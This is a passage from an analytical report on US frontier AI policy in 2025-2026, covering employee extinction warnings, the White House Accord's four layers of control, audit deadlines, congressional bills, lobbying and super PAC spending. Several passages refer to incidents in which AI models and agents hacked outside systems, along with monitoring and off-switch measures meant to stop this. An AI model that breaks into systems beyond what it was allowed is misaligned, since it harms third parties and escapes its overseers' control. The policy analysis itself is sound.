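The warnings came from people with ties to Anthropic, which publicly favours regulation. Eleven months earlier Sacks had accused the company of spreading fear to capture its regulators, and the September posts are open to the same charge. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the company's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A sceptic could say that investors would hear the warning as a boast about the product's power.

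The best reply is that Coxon gave up his job and his equity in the company, which could be worth a great deal if the share sale succeeded. He also criticised his former employer. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (2026), reports his view that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A company that wanted flattering publicity would hardly choose that message.

This reply is weaker for Hubinger and Marks, who kept their jobs. They might sincerely believe in the danger and still benefit if the public comes to see Anthropic as the one company that admits it. The newsletter also reports that Hubinger considered current models low-risk, so his message was not simply that the company's products were terrifying. The prospectus proves little either way, because American companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks and have a legal incentive to include even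 unlikely ones.

Whether Anthropic organised the warnings matters more to the question of influence than whether they were sincere. If it did, the reaction in Congress would be evidence that a company can create public alarm and use it to direct politicians. There is no sign in the public record that it did. Even if Anthropic had planned a campaign for binding rules, the immediate result was a document that contained none.

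### The White House Accord

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for all AI, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

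The text fills one page, with signatures on a second. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
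2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems are fixed.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

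The accord's wording suggests that the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta influenced its content more than Coxon did. The passage on models that hack other systems closely matches those incidents. The terms reflect the extinction warnings less clearly. Monitoring whether models behave as intended would be relevant to those warnings, but the companies had promised similar work before September, and nobody agreed to slow down or stop.

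The accord's supporters saw it as proof that companies could agree on common standards despite bitter disagreements about safety. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. Huang said that trust and innovation were not in conflict. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

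Critics could point out that the companies hire their own auditors, the government cannot fine anyone, and no official has to approve a model before its release. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The internal teams described in the accord would be of limited use if executives could ignore them in the same way. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, calls self-regulation a shared bet by Trump and the industry, and warns that if it fails, Washington will step in only after the damage. He also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans lacked trust in AI executives.

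Still, six companies had now voluntarily promised board oversight and the independent audits that California and New York had dropped from their laws. One explanation is that the alarm had made doing nothing riskier for them. Another is that a promise restricts a company less than a law does, because the company can interpret the promise loosely and abandon it later.

Judged by who gets their way when alarm and company preferences conflict, a voluntary promise at the height of the alarm looks like a success for industry. But the companies didn't all want the same thing, and some had publicly asked for federal legislation. In June OpenAI had published a blueprint for a federal framework that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)), though its record on SB 1047 is a reason to doubt how much it would accept in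 an actual bill. Even so, the accord most closely matched the stated wishes of Trump and Sacks, who had wanted to avoid new mandates all along. Trump could decide alone what the executive branch would do, and the House's leaders decided which bills got a vote. This fits the view that institutions determine the result at least as well as it fits the view that industry does.

### Deadlines without penalties

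The accord had no dates in it. Trump created a task force to carry out his AI policy, and Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described its job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 3 December its members met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published a timetable that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

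| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

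The timetable awkwardly calls for companies to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors would check. It sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out, and the boards only "aim" to meet. An auditor who found a serious problem in February would report it to the company, and the timetable doesn't require anyone to tell the government or the public.

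The dates make the promises easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask all six companies for the name of their auditor, and a refusal would embarrass the White House as well as the company. The government also stayed interested for more than two months after the September panic, longer than one would expect if its response were purely for show.

But the December deadlines are poor evidence of how long the effect of Coxon's warning lasted, because officials had newer reasons for concern by then. The same meeting dealt with AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and bank transfers. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

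### Bills before and after the warnings

Congress had not enacted any of its frontier AI bills by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) identifies three major proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They go far beyond Trump's June order and the September accord. Some of the legislative work predates the warnings, so the warnings cannot explain all of it.

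| Proposal | Main idea | When it was public | Begun before the warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | A federal framework that would override state laws for three years | Early June | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, by Trahan | In its revised form, a regulator that could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | July, and revised by December | Yes |
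| Bill by Representatives Lieu and Moran | An off switch that a person can operate in every AI system | By 11 September | Probably |
| Bill by Sanders and Representative Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI | Later in September | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | By early December | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm to outsiders | By early December | Unclear |

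The dates for the first two proposals come from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and from a guide for lobbyists published on 27 July, Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Work on a proposal must have started by its publication date and may have started earlier. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the next week. Staff rarely negotiate such a text in two days, so most of it must have existed before Coxon posted anything. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals already existed, and the warning gave their sponsors a better moment to bring them forward.

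The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act are more likely to have resulted from the autumn's events. Neither appears in Solender's account of what members were proposing on 11 September. Schiff's bill would also make approval before release compulsory, an idea that Hassett had floated in May and the White House had abandoned within weeks. But Mythos had made that idea familiar in Washington months before the extinction warnings, and the agent hacks were a separate reason to take it up.

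One provision of the SAFE AI Act fits the incidents better than the warnings. It would make developers liable when their models do something to third parties that the developers didn't intend, as happened in the hacks. Another provision would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which addresses the fear Coxon expressed but would not help with an ordinary security failure. If both provisions were new in the autumn, that would suggest that both the incidents and the warnings influenced the text.

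Proposals on federal preemption also moved against the wishes of companies, which had wanted a single federal rule. In June the most prominent bipartisan draft would have suspended state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In December none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws, including the bill by Trahan, who had co-written the June draft. The change came sometime in those six months, which also included the hacks, the warnings and an election that gave Democrats both houses of Congress. Comparing the July and December versions of the FRONTIER Act could show whether Trahan had given up preemption before Coxon resigned.

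The stronger proposals still need support from people the warnings did not persuade. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer in early December. Any of the bills would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override him, and in September he told companies to police themselves. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would not apply until the second half of 2028.

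## Whether lobbying, evidence and election money explain the outcomes

The bills before the new Congress give companies another chance to influence AI rules. Several of their methods leave public records, including comments to federal agencies, lobbying disclosures and campaign finance reports. If industry drives regulation, companies should be officials' main source of evidence, and they should usually get the outcomes they ask for and spend money to secure.

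### What companies tell federal agencies

An American agency that wants to issue a rule generally has to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them before it decides. Agencies also invite comments on broader questions about AI. Tran and colleagues gathered 40 of these proceedings, from ten agencies, that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. They analysed 2,664 comments, using a language model to find the sources each cited.

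For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than companies. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference in how often companies and other commenters cited their own work, though they had expected companies to do so unusually often. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were companies.

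Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators by controlling information. This is good evidence against the version in which company experts overwhelm an agency with studies, but weaker evidence against Wagner's version, which concerned sheer volume. Companies submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group, and comparing comments of equal length leaves out any advantage a company gains by writing more.

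Citations are also a poor measure of technical information, since a company can describe how its own model behaves without citing anyone. A company that withholds information about its model, which was the more common complaint in Wei and colleagues' interviews, would also produce comments with few sources. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal case to their associations.

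Many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether any comment changed a rule. They cite relevant research on other subjects, including Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their own policy.

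A company's name in a final rule therefore does not show that the company influenced the rule. The other third of the citations do not prove influence either, because an agency may have planned the change before it read the comment. But Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules in general. If businesses also have disproportionate influence on AI rules, the evidence in their comments is unlikely to be the reason.

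Neither Love nor Tran and colleagues could observe private contacts, because they worked from public documents. If an executive privately persuades an official to drop a requirement before the agency publishes its draft rule, the executive has no need to submit a comment about it. A researcher who compares the draft, the comments and the final rule would then find no influence. An executive order can leave even less to study. David Sacks reportedly stopped the signing of one in May 2026 with a phone call, and no agency had to invite comments on it.

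Ordinary people are largely missing from the study too. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, and removed duplicates from letter-writing campaigns. In one such campaign, artists and small studio owners complained that OpenAI and Google wanted "special carve outs in copyright law". The exclusions were reasonable, since short comments seldom cite anything and earlier research found that mass campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules. If public alarm does influence agencies, it probably does so more through politicians and the press than through comments.

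### Whose requests reached the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include, which lets researchers compare requests with results. It received 10,068 submissions, about 93% of them from individuals, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read submissions closely, analyzed their language by computer, and matched the positions they found to a set of worldviews about AI. Companies broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation, though they disagreed on much else. Civil society groups stressed trust, accountability and reducing risk. Carvão and his co-authors wrote while the White House was still finishing the plan, so they could establish what each group had asked for but not whether it succeeded.

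The finished plan, published in July 2025, lists more than 90 federal actions. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta (2026) compared the plan's topics with those in the submissions and found that individuals were underrepresented. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, wrote that much of the plan echoed industry lobbyists' talking points and avoided controversial issues such as AI safety and environmental costs. The claim about safety is overstated, because the plan called for testing frontier models for national security risks and for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

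OpenAI got only some of the policies it requested. It wanted the federal government to override state AI rules and protect developers' freedom to train models on copyrighted material, but the plan did neither. The plan only told agencies to consider whether a state's AI rules were burdensome before giving that state AI-related funds, and it did not mention copyright. OpenAI also wanted faster construction of data centres and help in selling American AI abroad, and Trump signed executive orders on both when he released the plan.

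IAPP's *AI in every home* points out that these orders bind federal agencies, while the plan does not. Judged by binding policy, companies did best on subsidies, permits and exports, where few voters had yet taken a side. A third order signed that day, against "woke AI", limits which models agencies may buy and reflects conservative politics more than the companies' requests.

The matches are still weak evidence of influence. In January 2025, before anyone sent in a comment, Trump ordered his staff to write a plan for American leadership in AI. Companies knew this and could phrase their requests accordingly, so some agreement was likely even if nobody in the White House read them. Requests that the president had shown no sign of favouring would be a better test. The closest example is copyright, on which the artists had also written in large numbers, and the plan gave neither the companies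 nor the artists what they wanted.

### What lobbying disclosures record

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles the reports, counted 458 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024, an increase of 41%. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. These totals predate the fights of 2025 and 2026, but they show that interest in AI policy spread well beyond the companies that build the models.

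Lobbying disclosures are a poor measure of influence. A company reports one total for all subjects, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $24 million Meta reported for 2024 went to lobbying on AI rather than on children's safety or taxes. Lobbyists list the agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted, but they do not have to name the officials or state what result they wanted. A count of companies lobbying on AI therefore includes both OpenAI and Anthropic even when they disagree, as they did over state laws in 2025.

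A company may also spend more because it is losing. Companies hire lobbyists when a bill threatens them, so heavy lobbying and strict proposals tend to appear together, even if the lobbyists weaken every proposal. To measure the lobbyists' effect, a researcher would need to know what the bill would have contained without them.

Some influence never appears in the disclosures. Federal law generally requires people to register as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive who phones the president twice a year would not have to register. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to companies, predicts that Democrats in Congress may look into AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to Trump's White House ballroom. These donations count as neither lobbying nor campaign spending.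 They may buy goodwill, but there is no public evidence that they have changed a rule.

### The fight over state laws

Federal preemption of state AI laws is the best test of the industry's power in Washington. Most of the large companies wanted it, Trump supported it, and his party controlled both houses of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026. It would have removed the main source of binding AI rules in the United States, including California's and New York's laws on frontier models.

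| When | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in the budget bill | The House passed it, and the Senate removed it 99–1 |
| November and December 2025 | Preemption as part of the annual defence bill | Republican leaders dropped it |
| December 2025 | An executive order against state AI laws | Trump signed it, but it could not cancel any law |
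| June 2026 | A three-year suspension, in a bipartisan draft | Not enacted, and absent from the leading proposals by December |

The Senate's vote on 1 July 2025 makes the opposition look more solid than it was. Supporters of the ban needed only a simple majority under the budget procedure, and two days earlier they had a deal. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians from AI, had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year ban that exempted some laws protecting them. She withdrew when critics said the exemptions were too weak. With the deal gone, nearly every senator voted to remove the ban, including Cruz, its main champion.

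The ban's opponents were also unusually influential. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against it. Many of them shared the public's worries about children and deepfakes, but they also had a reason to object that was unrelated to AI, since Congress was proposing to take away some of their power. Senators listen to governors of their own party even when voters are not worried. The defeat is therefore strong evidence that industry does not control Congress, but only partial evidence that public warnings were responsible.

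Trump's order of 11 December 2025 pursued the same aim with weaker tools. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from those states. He also asked his advisers for a federal bill that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. That exemption addressed one of the objections that had defeated the ban in July.

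The order's threat of lawsuits may have influenced states even though it cancelled no state laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's weakened RAISE Act eight days after the order, and a governor who expects a federal lawsuit has good reason to copy a law that another large state has already adopted. But the companies' lobbying alone would probably have led her to choose a similar text.

The November election made broad preemption even less likely. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, wrote that the results had upended Republican plans for preemption. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI in early 2027 with a narrower override of state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to survive.

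Even a Congress friendly to the companies did not pass the preemption of state law they wanted, nor the strict federal rules their opponents wanted. Each side could block the other, and the states kept legislating. This outcome suits a company that wants no new federal duties, but not one that wants to be free of California's rules.

### What the campaign money bought

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate vote, to help elect politicians who favoured light regulation and a single national law. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology companies' political money, says the network is explicitly modelled on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake. The timing suggests that its backers turned to elections after lobbying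 failed to secure preemption.

Its opponents were better funded than campaigners against an industry usually are, because Anthropic was the chief source of money for one of their networks, Public First. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, compiled the spending and results from official filings and news reports up to 6 November:

| Network | Main donors | Reported spending | Results in the general election |
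|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and allies, for light regulation | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | $27.9 million | Leading the Future lost three competitive races and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First, for stronger safeguards | Anthropic and some of its staff | Part of $44.4 million | Democrats won; Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, against politicians close to the industry | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | The rest of the $44.4 million | Every politician they targeted lost |

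Other totals differ because they measure different things. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 seats. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million, but this includes unspent money and gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors. The Brockmans alone gave at least $25 million, about fourteen times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024.

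The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, was running for Congress, and an early advertisement against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher despite the larger spending on his behalf, which counts against the idea that money decides such contests. Leading the Future could claim to have kept a legislator it disliked out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not set back the policy the group opposed.

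Leading the Future then became much more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated a week before the election that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. The experts Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest late expenditure, $4.8 million according to press reports, supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

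Public First's results suggest that voters were not punishing the industry's candidates, because the candidates' party predicted the results far better than the source of their money did. Public First backed candidates from both parties for the same reason, with money from the same donors. Four of its Democrats in closely watched races won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, while four of its five Republicans in Gage's account lost. If support for AI safety had decided these races, the Republicans should have done better.

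The same caution applies to the two groups that attacked the industry's allies, whose targets all lost. Gage counts eleven defeats, but that includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten politicians were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House. Gage warns that the effects of the money and of the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

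Super PACs can also raise their win rate by backing candidates who are already expected to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The group's spokesman could still report an overall success rate of about 92%. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. Donors may back such candidates to earn a future member's gratitude, so the money may buy influence even if it doesn't win close races.

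If election money has an effect, most of it may come from legislators' fear of the groups that spend it. White thinks the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress depends largely on members' belief that the groups can end their careers. Hashim expects members to fear the AI industry's groups less after November. If so, the election weakened the industry in a way that seat counts don't measure, although Leading the Future still had more than $20 million and said it was preparing for 2028.

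The advertisements did little to change how the public thought about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. An advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". If donors had believed they could persuade voters to support light regulation, their advertisements would presumably have mentioned it more often. This counts against the idea that industry controls the public narrative about AI, at least by the autumn of 2026.

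### Whether AI decided votes

Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI. WilmerHale lists the main subjects as lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is high for an issue that ranked below unemployment and climate change in Seismic's 2025 survey, though the two surveys asked different questions of different people.

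That result does not mean that AI changed most of those votes. A lifelong Democrat may call AI a major factor and still vote as before, and a voter can name several major factors. The poll also combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of noise, water use or electricity prices without having any view on AI. Hashim concludes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford add in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that AI probably touched on other issues that did decide votes, including the economy, corruption and a sense that the government serves the wealthy.

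The ballot measures are the clearest evidence of what voters wanted, because they did not involve a party or a candidate. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. These results may limit the industry more quickly than any safety law, because companies need data centres to train models. But land-use rules have little to do with what a model may do once it exists, and the people who warned of extinction or biased software had not focused mainly on data centres.

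The election will probably affect AI law mainly by changing who controls Congress. WilmerHale counted 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races still open. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so on that count Democrats would need five Republican votes. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would need 12 more senators and 34 more representatives. Voters who were thinking mainly about prices or Trump may therefore have done more for AI regulation than either campaign network, though Democrats would still need Republican help to pass it.

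A vote on preemption in 2027 would allow a better test of the money's influence than the election did. Researchers could compare members who had Leading the Future's support with members of the same party, from similar districts, who did not. They would also need to check what each member had said about state laws before the money arrived, because the network chose its candidates partly for their views.
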